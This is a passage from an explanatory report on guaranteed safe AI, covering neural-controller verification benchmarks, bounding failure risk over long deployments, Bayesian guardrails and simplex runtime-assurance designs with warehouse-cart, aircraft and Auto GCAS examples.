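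The assumptions favour the system. The other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft receiving advice always follows it immediately. Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer between checks, enough to pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets could extend the method to cover the time between checks.

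For comparison, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations. When the aircraft started at different heights and were losing their vertical separation, there was an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, or about one for every 21 million simulations. None of the collisions in these 150 million runs involved an own speed above 343 feet per second, so testing alone would not have revealed the collision at 964.1 feet per second.

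Sheikhi and Bak (2023) later proposed the complete system as a benchmark for other tools. The twelve problems in the 2026 competition include the simpler VerticalCAS but not the complete system.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Four tools took part in the 2026 competition, all on the same hardware. The table lists some of the problems and the number of decisions in each, calculated from the problem's period and control interval. A tool is missing from a row if the report gives no result for it.

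| System | Period | Decisions | Proofs, with computing time | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 5 s | 50 | immrax 0.1 s, JuliaReach 0.5 s, CROWN-Reach 2.9 s, CORA 3.2 s | none |
| Cart on a spring | 20 s | 20 | CROWN-Reach 2.9 s, CORA 9 s, JuliaReach 66 s | none |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 1 s | 20 | CROWN-Reach 67 s, JuliaReach 825 s | CORA |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | 30 | CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s | JuliaReach |
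| The same robot, robust training | 6 s | 30 | CORA 2.3 s, JuliaReach 7.6 s, CROWN-Reach 22 s, immrax 33 s | none |
| Small drone | 5 s | 50 | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 3,466 s | JuliaReach |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | 500 | CORA 227 s, from a smaller starting set | no proof for the full set |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | none for the full set | CORA, JuliaReach |

The longest period for which any tool proved the full claim was 20 seconds, for the cart on a spring. The controllers are small, with no more than a thousand neurons each, so a language model is far larger than anything the tools attempted. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. JuliaReach became much faster, cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but this did not let it prove more.

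The length of the period is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to find. JuliaReach took nearly 14 minutes to find a proof covering one second of the double pendulum, but just over a minute for 20 seconds of the cart on a spring. For the balanced pole, whose controller acts every 0.02 seconds, the number of decisions seems to matter more. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the bounds looser. CORA succeeded only with the starting range of each variable reduced to 40 percent of its original size.

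In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaching another must keep below a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. CORA's simulated flights looked stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time". The report attributes the failures to the unusual curved speed limit. The starting conditions also leave little slack. In the closest and fastest permitted starting state, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. When JuliaReach started from half the range of speeds, it proved in 7 seconds of computing that the spacecraft stays below the limit for all 40 seconds.

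Comparing simulations with the enclosure is a good way to learn why a proof reaches no further. If the simulated paths stay close together while the enclosure widens, most of the growth probably comes from the method, and a better shape, more splitting or a different tool may extend the reach. If the simulated paths spread out too, the uncertainty is real, and the operator needs better feedback, better measurements or a shorter period. Simulations can miss rare paths, as the aircraft example shows, so this comparison provides evidence about the verifier but cannot replace the proof.

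It may be easiest to change the controller. The robust robot's controller was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the ordinary one. But a controller called robust can still violate its specification. The competition's "more robust" double pendulum controller did, although its specification was stricter than the other controller's, and three tools found the violation in under six seconds.

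A small change in the world model can also reverse a result. immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, whereas the real benchmark controllers act at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, but immrax found a violation. A reviewer should therefore check that the timing in a proof's model matches that of the installed system.

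### Is the enclosure tight enough to be useful?

Unlike the benchmark systems, most of the world does not obey short equations. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete sets of symbolic rules needed to prove safety guarantees. Critics doubt, for example, that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe, since predicting whether a new virus is dangerous might require simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule.

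Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model need not predict exactly what will happen, as long as it allows for everything that could happen. The cart's model assumes only a maximum walking speed, and does not explain why people walk where they do. For DNA, the proponents suggest checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and refusing to make the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This would be far less work than simulating a body.

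The reply is right about exactness, but it doesn't settle whether the resulting model permits anything useful. The DNA check would also block some gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and it wouldn't stop someone ordering the sequence for a toxin that does harm in another way. The problem is worse for human behaviour. A model in which people may do anything after reading a message is sound, but a verifier that used it would have to block every message.

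We can test this by calculating how often the verifier would let the system act. Suppose the warehouse has on average one person per 100 m², scattered at random, and the cart may travel at its full 2 m/s only if nobody is close enough to be at risk before it can stop. The clear distance it needs depends on how fast people might move and how long the cart goes between sensor readings. The table gives that distance and, in brackets, the share of time the cart could drive at full speed.

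| Assumed top speed of people | Reading every 0.1 s | Reading every 1 s | Reading every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2.85 m (77%) | 6 m (32%) | 37.5 m (practically never) |
| 3 m/s | 4.5 m (53%) | 9 m (8%) | 54 m (practically never) |
| 6 m/s | 7.8 m (15%) | 15 m (0.1%) | 87 m (practically never) |

All nine models in the table support valid proofs, but the ones in the lower right are useless. The table does not include the guarantee period. The cart's one-hour claim is practical because the cart takes a new reading every tenth of a second and the proof accounts for those future readings. A proof about a fixed plan, carried out without new readings, would have to allow for everything people might do in the meantime. An operator who hears that a ten-second guarantee is impossible should ask whether the calculation includes the system's reactions.

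People in warehouses do sometimes run, so 1.5 m/s is probably too low a limit to assume for their speed, but the rows show that raising it to 6 m/s would leave the cart driving at full speed only 15 percent of the time. Slowing the cart to 0.5 m/s would let it stop in a quarter of a second. Even if people may run at 3 m/s, it would then need only 1.16 m of clear space and could drive about 96 percent of the time.

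## Adding up the chance of failure over a deployment

Even if a proof covers an hour of the warehouse cart's work, the world model could still be wrong during that hour. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the chance of safety over *n* steps is at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, the formula introduced earlier from a footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues.

### When the formula holds

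The formula multiplies together the chances that the model is right at each step, given that it was right at every earlier one. So ε has to limit the chance of an error given no earlier error, though the footnote does not state this condition explicitly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) does state it for a similar quantity, defining the chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step given that none has happened before, and then multiplying these chances.

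The condition that no error has happened earlier matters when errors are spread out in time. Suppose a courier runs through the warehouse exactly once an hour, at a random moment, and the cart's model assumes that nobody runs. If the run lasts one step and the hour has 36,000 steps, the chance that it falls on any particular step is 1 in 36,000. Using that figure in the formula gives a 37 percent chance of an hour without an error, but the true chance is zero. If the courier has not run before the last step, they are certain to run then, so the chance of an error at that step, given no earlier error, is 1 rather than 1 in 36,000.

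A weaker bound holds without the condition. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. It implies that the probability of safety is at least 1 − *n*ε, which is correctly zero in the courier's case.

### The cart's hour, shift and week

Suppose the cart's model is wrong with probability at most one in a million in each 0.1-second step. The table shows the highest chance of failure that each bound allows.

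| Running time | Steps | With the condition, 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> | Without it, *n*ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| One eight-hour shift | 288,000 | 25% | 29% |
| Five shifts | 1,440,000 | 76% | over 100%, so no information |

While the total is small, the two bounds nearly agree, so an operator who can't justify the condition loses little by simply adding.

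A one-in-a-million chance of failure per step is too high for the cart, which takes a million steps in 28 hours. To limit the chance of failure to one in a million per hour, ε would have to be about 2.8 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per step. Testing one cart could not establish this, because confirming even the hourly figure with 95 percent confidence would take about three million hours without a failure, or some 340 years. The figure would have to come from an analysis of the possible causes of failure, or from the operating records of many carts.

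These percentages are upper bounds, so a 25 percent bound for a shift does not mean that one shift in four ends with an injury. ε may be well above the true rate of errors, and most errors do no harm, because somebody who runs at the far end of the warehouse is in no danger from the cart. Errors also tend to last. If each run lasts five seconds, the model is wrong for 50 steps in a row, and the sum counts that run 50 times. The chance that anyone runs during the hour would then be nearer 0.07 percent than 3.6 percent. An operator can use these arguments to justify a lower figure, but a reviewer then has to check the assumption behind each one.

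### Certificates that bound the risk over a period

Adding up ε treats every step alike, whether the cart is in the middle of its lane or about to leave it. If the disturbances have known probabilities, a verifier can take the system's state into account. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, search for a function *B* of the state that works like a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least *B*<sub>0</sub> outside the safe region, and inside the region rises by at most *c* per step on average.

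To see how such a score limits the risk, imagine that the system freezes as soon as it leaves the safe region, so that an escape still counts if the real system would have come back. The score starts at *B*(*x*<sub>0</sub>), where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state. After *T* steps, its average over all possible runs is at most *B*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) + *cT*. Every run that escaped has a score of at least *B*<sub>0</sub>. If a share *P* of the runs escaped, these runs alone add at least *P* × *B*<sub>0</sub> to the average, and the others cannot lower it because no score is negative. Therefore

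*P* ≤ (*B*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) + *cT*) / *B*<sub>0</sub>

The term *B*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) reflects how close to danger the system starts, and *cT* is the risk that builds up over time. If *c* were zero, the score would not rise on average, and it would be called a supermartingale. The bound would then not depend on *T*, so the guarantee would need no end date.

Steinhardt and Tedrake point out that no such score exists for most noisy systems, unless the noise fades away near the state where the system comes to rest. The score is lowest at that state, so any random push from there raises it. A more basic obstacle is that the system will eventually fail with probability 1 if the pushes have no maximum size and the controller can recover only from moderate ones. In that case, no limit below 100 percent on the chance of failure can hold for all time.

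The bound depends heavily on the choice of score. Consider again the cart that halves its deviation from a painted line at each decision, but with pushes from the floor that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm instead of being at most 1 cm. The cart starts on the line and must stay within 10 cm of it. If the score is the square of the deviation, *c* is 1 and *B*<sub>0</sub> is 100, so the bound reaches 100 percent after 100 steps, or ten seconds. Steinhardt and Tedrake use scores that grow exponentially with the square of the deviation. With one of these, e<sup>*x*²/4</sup> − 1, *c* is about 0.41 and *B*<sub>0</sub> is about 72 billion, so the bound for an hour is about one in five million.

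In their own examples, even the better scores can give loose bounds. For a pendulum balanced upright, they certified that the chance of tipping more than 30 degrees in an hour (360,000 steps) was below one in a thousand for a fairly large range of starting states. Using a simplified, linear model of the pendulum, they estimated the chance at about 10<sup>−10</sup>. Steinhardt and Tedrake argue that an engineer mostly wants to know which starting states are, say, 99 percent safe, and that the certificate comes close to the estimate on that question.

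The certificate gave a worse result for a wheel made of spokes rolling down an uneven slope. Another team had calculated that the wheel would roll for an average of 643,600 impacts before stopping. With a simplified description of the slope's randomness, the certificate guaranteed at least an even chance that the wheel would still be rolling after 12,647 impacts. With the full description, that number fell to 50 impacts. A crude calculation based on the shallowest slope that keeps the wheel rolling gave a better result, an expected 313 impacts.

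The method can handle many variables. For a heating system with seven rooms, each check took 17 seconds on average, whereas a method that divides the temperatures into a grid took 11 hours for five rooms. However, the faster method only works for systems whose equations are polynomials. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) removes this restriction by training neural networks as both the controller and the certificate.

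### Dividing an error allowance over the steps

Nobody has a reliable bell curve for how pedestrians walk, but conformal prediction can use recordings of them instead. This statistical technique puts error margins around the output of any predictor. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a robot and a simulated car among pedestrians.

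To set a safety margin around predictions of where people will walk, researchers train a neural network to make the predictions and test it on recordings it has not seen. They sort its errors by size and use one of the largest as the margin. If 95 percent of the recordings stay within that error, with a small correction for the limited number of recordings, a new pedestrian will stay within the margin with probability at least 95 percent. The proof's only assumption about how people walk is that the new pedestrian behaves like those in the recordings.

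That covers one prediction. For a period of *T* steps with a total error allowance δ, Lindemann and colleagues give each step an allowance of δ/*T*. By the union bound, all the margins then hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A longer period leaves a smaller allowance for each step, so the margin has to be a value higher up the list. The table shows this for 1,500 recordings and a total allowance of 5 percent.

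| Steps covered | Allowance per step | Error that sets the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 75th largest |
| 10 | 0.5% | 7th largest |
| 30 | 0.17% | 2nd largest |
| 60 | 0.083% | the largest |
| 76 | 0.066% | none, because the margin would have to be infinite |

The number of recordings must be at least *T*/δ − 1. With a 5 percent allowance, the cart's hour of 36,000 steps would require about 720,000 recordings, each an hour long.

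Lindemann and colleagues met this limit in their car test. Each drive lasted 30 seconds, with two decisions a second, so *T* should have been 60, but they set it to 30 because they had only 1,500 recordings. Over all 60 steps, the guarantee from the same margins drops from 95 percent to 90. They also used the smallest of the margins they had measured at different times, and let the planner relax the safety constraint when its model of the car did not match the simulator. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover these drives. Still, there was only one violation of the safety distance in 100 drives.

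New observations help here, as they did for the cart. A plan fixed at the start needs margins for predictions many steps ahead, and no such plan could meet them for the 60-step drive. A controller that replans at every step only needs a correct margin for the next step. The allowed chance of failure per step is still δ/*T*, but predictions for the next half-second are much more accurate than those for half a minute ahead.

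The 95 percent is an average over situations and over the recordings that the engineers happened to collect, so it does not meet the stricter requirement that the limit hold for every starting state. The method also assumes that the vehicle does not affect how people behave, but warehouse staff may grow bolder around the cart, as drivers may around driverless cars. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will shift in this way over long periods. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more planners that use the method.

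### A limit on the harm from each action

When an AI agent has a wide range of tasks, we may not even know which theory of its surroundings is correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action against many theories and blocks it if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm.

The guardrail starts with a list of theories, each with a prior weight for how plausible the theory is before any observations. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks a proposed action if the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory exceeds a threshold *C*.

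Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at every step. This requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. The proof uses the fact that one divided by the true theory's weight is a supermartingale, meaning that it does not rise on average as observations come in. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ, so the true theory stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ.

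The true theory must be on the list from the start, with a weight above zero. Choosing α also requires a lower limit on that weight, although nobody knows which theory is true. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ at 5 percent, α has to be below 0.00005. A longer list needs a smaller α, which keeps more far-fetched theories under consideration. A second theorem removes the need to choose α when observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, but it applies only after an unknown number of observations, so an operator could not tell when the guarantee had begun.

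Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated machine with ten levers and 1,024 possible reward patterns. The machine explodes if a reward is too high, so a lever that gives high rewards is also dangerous. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail allowed more actions and the agent died often. At middling values, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averages over all the theories and has no such theorem. Preventing excessive caution is first on their list of open problems, which also includes calculating the weights for realistic theories and allowing for errors in that calculation.

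In the theorem, "at every step" means that all the risk estimates are high enough, not that no harm will occur. If each action has a 10 percent chance of harm, the chance of harm over 25 actions is 93 percent, according to a footnote in the paper. In the test, the agent often died when *C* was 10 percent, even with a guardrail that used the true theory.

To extend the result to *T* actions, add the risks. The chance of harm is at most δ + *TC*, because the chance that the theorem fails, δ, counts only once, while each action can add a risk of up to the threshold *C*. To keep the total at 2 percent over 25 actions with δ at 1 percent, *C* must be 0.04 percent. The estimate for each action must also account for earlier actions and include delayed harm, which requires the effect period discussed earlier. The agent also needs something safe to do when the guardrail blocks every action. In the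 test, the episode ended when this happened.

A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), separates the limit for one answer from the limit for a whole deployment. It measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it does not. A guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more (unrelated to the α above). A separate limit, *A*<sub>safe</sub>, applies to the total increase over the whole series of answers, compared with a system that never answers. The second limit is necessary because small increases can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds by 0.01, the odds of harm would end up about 22,000 times as high.

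The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that breaks the deployment-wide limit. It relies on the argument that training does not favour such predictors and that they are rare, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. It does not turn α into a value for *A*<sub>safe</sub>, and an appendix assumes that the guardrail is adequate for the whole series. The theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, although an operator has to allow for those too.

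*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a guarantee for the whole sequence of actions, without adding up the risk of each one. Its agent returns control to a trusted mentor when its own uncertainty makes optimisation look risky. The proof shows that the agent's own strategy will not cause any given event with a short enough description before a mentor has caused it. The protection depends on how safely the mentor acts, because it no longer covers an event once a mentor has caused it. The agent also reasons with an idealised prior over all computable worlds, and the paper leaves a version that a computer could run to future work.

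### Spending a risk budget

Using the union bound, an operator can choose an acceptable total chance of failure and divide it among the hours of a deployment. Suppose the warehouse accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that the cart injures somebody in a year of 2,000 working hours. Divided equally, that allows a chance of one in two million for each hour. The operator can also divide it unequally, and it makes sense to allow more for the hours in which risk is hard to reduce.

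| Use of the budget | How many | Allowance for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | 1,800 | 0.0000002 | 0.00036 |
| Hours when lorries unload | 200 | 0.000003 | 0.0006 |
| Errors present from the start, such as wrong brake data or a fault in the verifier | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Whole year | | | 0.001 |

The operator cannot reuse an hour's share of the allowed risk just because the hour passed without an accident, since the cart still ran the risk. If the cart is switched off for an hour, the operator may give that hour's share to a later hour. Such transfers are sound as long as each period's bound accounts for everything that has happened so far and the shares never add up to more than the total.

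Starting a new budget with every renewal is a mistake. A supplier who guarantees a chance of failure of at most one in a million per hour, and renews the guarantee for 2,000 hours, has guaranteed only one in 500 for the year. The bound also grows with the number of copies. If a company runs 500 carts and each uses its full yearly budget of one in a thousand, the bound on the chance of at least one injury is 50 percent.

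An open-ended deployment can have a finite risk budget only if the yearly shares shrink over time. If the first year gets half of the total, the second a quarter, and so on, the tenth gets less than a thousandth, so the system would have to become much safer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that could achieve this by learning from a mentor. They prove that, in general, an agent that learns during operation must either keep asking for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the deployment gets longer, and the agent asks for help less and less often. The guarantee therefore depends on having a competent person available, especially early on.

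### Causes that several failures share

The union bound holds whether or not failures are independent, but multiplying their probabilities is safe only if they are. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard example of two redundant parts. If each fails with probability at most 1/*n* and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/*n*². They suggest that this could apply to a vehicle's different sensors, or to several AI models that each look for malicious inputs.

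Suppose the cart has a camera and a laser scanner, and each misses a person one time in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person one time in 100 million. But if dust blocks both sensors one time in 100,000, the combined rate is at least a thousand times as high. Without any evidence about shared causes, the operator can claim only that the combined rate is no worse than a single sensor's one in 10,000. Independence is even harder to defend for several AI models trained on much the same data, since an input that causes an error in one may well cause errors in the others.

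A single cause can also affect many periods. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the brakes have been weaker than the data sheet says since the day the cart was delivered. Every hour then has a 1 percent chance of starting with a wrong model, but the chance for the whole year is also 1 percent. Adding 1 percent for each of 2,000 hours would give a valid but useless bound, so the operator should count this error once and add only the risks that arise as time passes. With ε at one in a million per step, the total including the 1 percent is 4.6 percent for an hour and 1.01 percent for ten seconds.

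Shortening the period therefore removes almost all of the risk that builds up over time, but it doesn't reduce the risk that was there from the start. An operator who doubts the brakes should measure the braking distance, because a ten-second guarantee based on the wrong distance is no safer in its first second than a year-long one. Similarly, a backup controller that relies on the same brakes and scanner as the advanced controller may fail just when it has to take over.

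## Making sure the system can stop safely

A backup controller can prevent harm only if it takes over in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car won't hit the wall for another 13 milliseconds. A guarantee of no collision for the next ten milliseconds would be true, but that is too little time to save the car.

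A guarantee that covers only harm within its period can let a system reach a state where later harm is unavoidable, and a shorter period makes this problem worse. A warehouse cart with a half-second guarantee could satisfy it while driving at somebody it no longer has room to avoid, as long as the collision happens after the half-second ends. Designers therefore verify that the system stays recoverable, meaning that some available backup plan still avoids all harm.

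A vehicle heading straight for a wall is in a recoverable state as long as *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, where *v* is its speed, *a* its deceleration under full braking and *d* its distance to the wall. At twice the speed, it needs four times the distance to stop. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same condition for a spacecraft that drifts towards an obstacle and has thrusters instead of brakes.

The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some possible control would keep the system safe forever. A real backup plan usually covers only part of it. If the cart's only backup is to brake, a state counts as unrecoverable when the cart could swerve around a person but couldn't stop in time. A backup that covers more of the kernel therefore gives the advanced controller more freedom.

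To prove that a state is recoverable, the verifier also needs a lower bound on what the backup can achieve. The heated house's world model gave only the most that the boiler can warm the house in an hour. That was enough to prove four hours of safety, but not to prove that turning on the boiler would rescue a cold house. Suppose the installer confirms that the radiators take up to ten minutes to warm up, and that the house then always gains at least 1 °C an hour at full power. The house may lose another 0.25 °C while the radiators warm up, so at 8.1 °C it is already too late to be sure of staying above 8 °C. The AI system makes a decision every ten minutes, and if it leaves the boiler off for one more step, the house may lose a further 0.25 °C. The thermostat therefore has to take over whenever the house is below 8.5 °C at the time of a decision.

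### The simplex architecture

Simplex is a standard design for switching to a backup in time. At every step, a decision module chooses between an advanced controller and a backup controller. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers developed Simplex about 20 years earlier for industrial process control.

In the classic version, engineers certify the backup controller and the decision module before deployment. They identify a region of states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe forever. During operation, the decision module predicts where the advanced controller's next command would take the system. If the predicted state is inside the region, the system carries out the command. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over while the system is still inside the region.

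The advanced controller can be anything, including a neural network or a person. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the advanced controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the proof after updating the controller. A company could retrain its network every week and keep the same proof, as long as the physical equipment didn't change.

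Finding the region is the difficult part. If it is too large, the system can enter states from which the backup controller cannot recover. If it is too small, the decision module switches to the backup when it doesn't need to. Standard methods tend to give regions that are much too small, especially for systems with many variables.

An alternative is to store only a small set of obviously safe states, such as all the states in which the cart stands still, and simulate the backup controller during operation to see whether it would get there. Hobbs and colleagues define a state *x* as safe if both of these conditions hold:

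- φ(*t*; *x*) ∈ *C*<sub>A</sub> for every *t* from 0 to *T*
- φ(*T*; *x*) ∈ *C*<sub>b</sub>

Here φ(*t*; *x*) is the state the system reaches after the backup controller runs for time *t* from *x*. *C*<sub>A</sub> is the set of states that break no safety rule, and *C*<sub>b</sub>, the backup set, is a subset of *C*<sub>A</sub> that the system never leaves while the backup controller is running. A simulation of length *T* can support a safety claim with no time limit because it ends in *C*<sub>b</sub>, and an existing proof covers the time after that.

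If engineers choose a larger backup set, they have to do more mathematics beforehand, but the simulation can be shorter, which gives errors in the model less time to grow. If the model is uncertain, a single simulated path is not enough, and the decision module has to compute the reachable set under the backup controller instead.

### A backup controller that nobody has verified

Many good planning methods are hard to certify in advance, which rules them out as backup controllers in classic simplex. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, remove the requirement by checking each backup plan during operation. The group first published the design in 2021. It is called "black-box" because the proof uses no information about how either controller works. At each step:

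1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends that command into a plan by listing the commands that should follow it.
3. The decision module checks the command and the plan together. It accepts them only if the system would stay safe throughout the plan and permanently afterwards.
4. If it accepts, the system carries out the advanced controller's command, and the decision module stores the rest of the plan. If it rejects them, the system carries out the next command of the plan already in storage.

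Suppose the nearest person is 3 m from the cart, and the advanced controller proposes another step at 2 m/s. The backup controller adds a plan to brake to a stop. The step and the braking together need the 2.85 m of clear space calculated earlier, so the decision module accepts the combined plan. If the person walks straight towards the cart, the gap is 2.65 m at the next decision. The advanced controller proposes driving on, which would again need 2.85 m, so the decision module rejects the proposal. The cart follows the stored braking plan and stops with 15 cm to spare.

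If the backup controller has a fault and plans to accelerate towards the person, the decision module rejects that plan too, and the cart brakes as before. The fault may make the cart stop unnecessarily, but it can't cause a collision. The proof still relies on the decision module, the world model and a safe plan being stored when the cart starts. A stationary cart has a safe plan because it can stay where it is.

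### Experiments with robots and F-16s

In one case study, the group used model-predictive control to supply backup plans for 12 robots. This technique plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. It often works well, but it is hard to prove in advance that it will always find a safe plan. The decision module rejected the advanced controller's proposals 10 times, and no robots collided. In each case, the advanced controller may have proposed something dangerous, or the planner may have missed a safe plan that existed. Either way, the robots were safe because they had a stored plan.

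The other case study used simulated F-16s whose neural networks sometimes chose unsafe actions. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. In a test with three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the original system, while the smallest distance under black-box simplex was 1,602 feet. Bak and Tran's proof about the ACAS Xu networks does not cover this scenario because it concerns only two aircraft.

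The group also ran a case with 15 aircraft. Three aircraft form three pairs and fifteen form 105, so there are many more possible collisions to rule out at each point of the plan.

When the group included uncertainty, the set of possible states grew over the 12 steps of the plan, and each check took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, compared with the 100 milliseconds the cart has between decisions. Like the cart, the system takes new measurements before each check, so the growth does not build up over a whole flight.

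### How many steps need checking?

Ammann, defending guaranteed safe AI, argues that black-box simplex requires checking the advanced controller over only a short period, of at least two steps. If the advanced controller is about to take the system out of the recoverable states, the backup controller can take over at the next step.

We can test this on the cart by listing everything its decision module has to establish before it accepts another step at full speed.

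| Part of the check | Time | The cart travels | A person may walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more command from the advanced controller | 0.1 s | 0.2 m | 0.15 m |
| Braking under the backup controller | 1 s | 1 m | 1.5 m |
| Standing still afterwards | no limit | 0 m | any distance |

The first two rows cover 1.1 seconds, in which the cart moves 1.2 m and a person moves 1.65 m. The total is 2.85 m, as before.

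Ammann is right about the advanced controller, which accounts for only the first 0.1 seconds. Her second step sensibly allows for slow computers. If a check takes a whole step, the cart is already carrying out one command while the decision module checks the next. The first two rows then take 1.2 seconds and need 3.2 m. Even so, nobody has to predict what a neural network will do ten minutes ahead, which is probably the hardest part of any longer proof.

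But the check continues past two steps and follows the backup plan to its end, which takes ten more steps for the cart. The final row has no time limit, so there is still a long-term claim, but it is now about a parked cart instead of a neural network.

A parked cart cannot violate the cart's safety guarantee, but it could violate a broader one that also forbade blocking a fire exit. The backup plan would then have to end at a permitted parking place. If the nearest one were 40 m away and the cart drove there at 0.5 m/s, the plan would last 80 seconds. People could walk 120 m in that time, so a fixed list of commands could not be safe. The backup controller would have to react to people on the way, and someone would have to prove that those reactions were safe and that the cart would eventually arrive.

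### Faster checks and fewer interventions

Black-box simplex does its proofs during operation, when time is short. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that such designs may miss their deadlines on the small computers inside robots. If the decision module treats a late answer as a rejection, the system carries out the next command in its stored plan. The operator then only has to guarantee that this switch happens on time, but if the computer is often late, the advanced controller will do little.

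Jäger and colleagues move most of the work back to the design stage. They use several backup controllers and compute in advance the regions from which each can recover under different conditions. During operation, the decision module combines the regions that fit the current situation and can also switch between backup controllers, for example to recover sooner. They tested the method in simulations and on a real robot, with an advanced controller trained by imitation, and the system stayed safe when they injected faults. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, and the worst case was still under 10 percent of the time between commands. Since the worst case was nearly 150 times the average, an average is a poor basis for setting a deadline.

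Switching back to the advanced controller as soon as the danger has passed can also cause problems, because the system may flip rapidly between controllers, which wears out motors and annoys passengers. Many designs therefore require a minimum time in backup mode. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), whose experiments included a Clearpath Husky robot, this minimum was 12.45 seconds. The decision module apparently never had to intervene on a smoothly curving path, but it did on a square path with sharp corners, and each intervention left the cautious controller in charge for a long time.

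*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) calls existing switching rules far too conservative and notes that some can, in principle, allow safety violations. It uses reinforcement learning to look for a rule that keeps a set of simulated aircraft safe while leaving the experimental controller in charge as much as possible. The resulting rule used that controller more than earlier methods did.

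*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks certificates, such as the barrier functions described earlier, while the system runs. Proving in advance that a neural network certificate is correct for every state can be very hard, so the method verifies it only over a limited stretch ahead of the system's current position.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes simplex as the protective layer around machines that use large general-purpose models, because such systems cannot yet be completely verified. The paper is a research agenda, however, and every application described so far has been a vehicle or robot whose movements follow known equations.

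### Auto GCAS

The best-known system of this kind in regular service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The pilot serves as the advanced controller, and nobody has to model what the pilot might do next.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover when Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, reports on its *Auto GCAS* page that the student woke up during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

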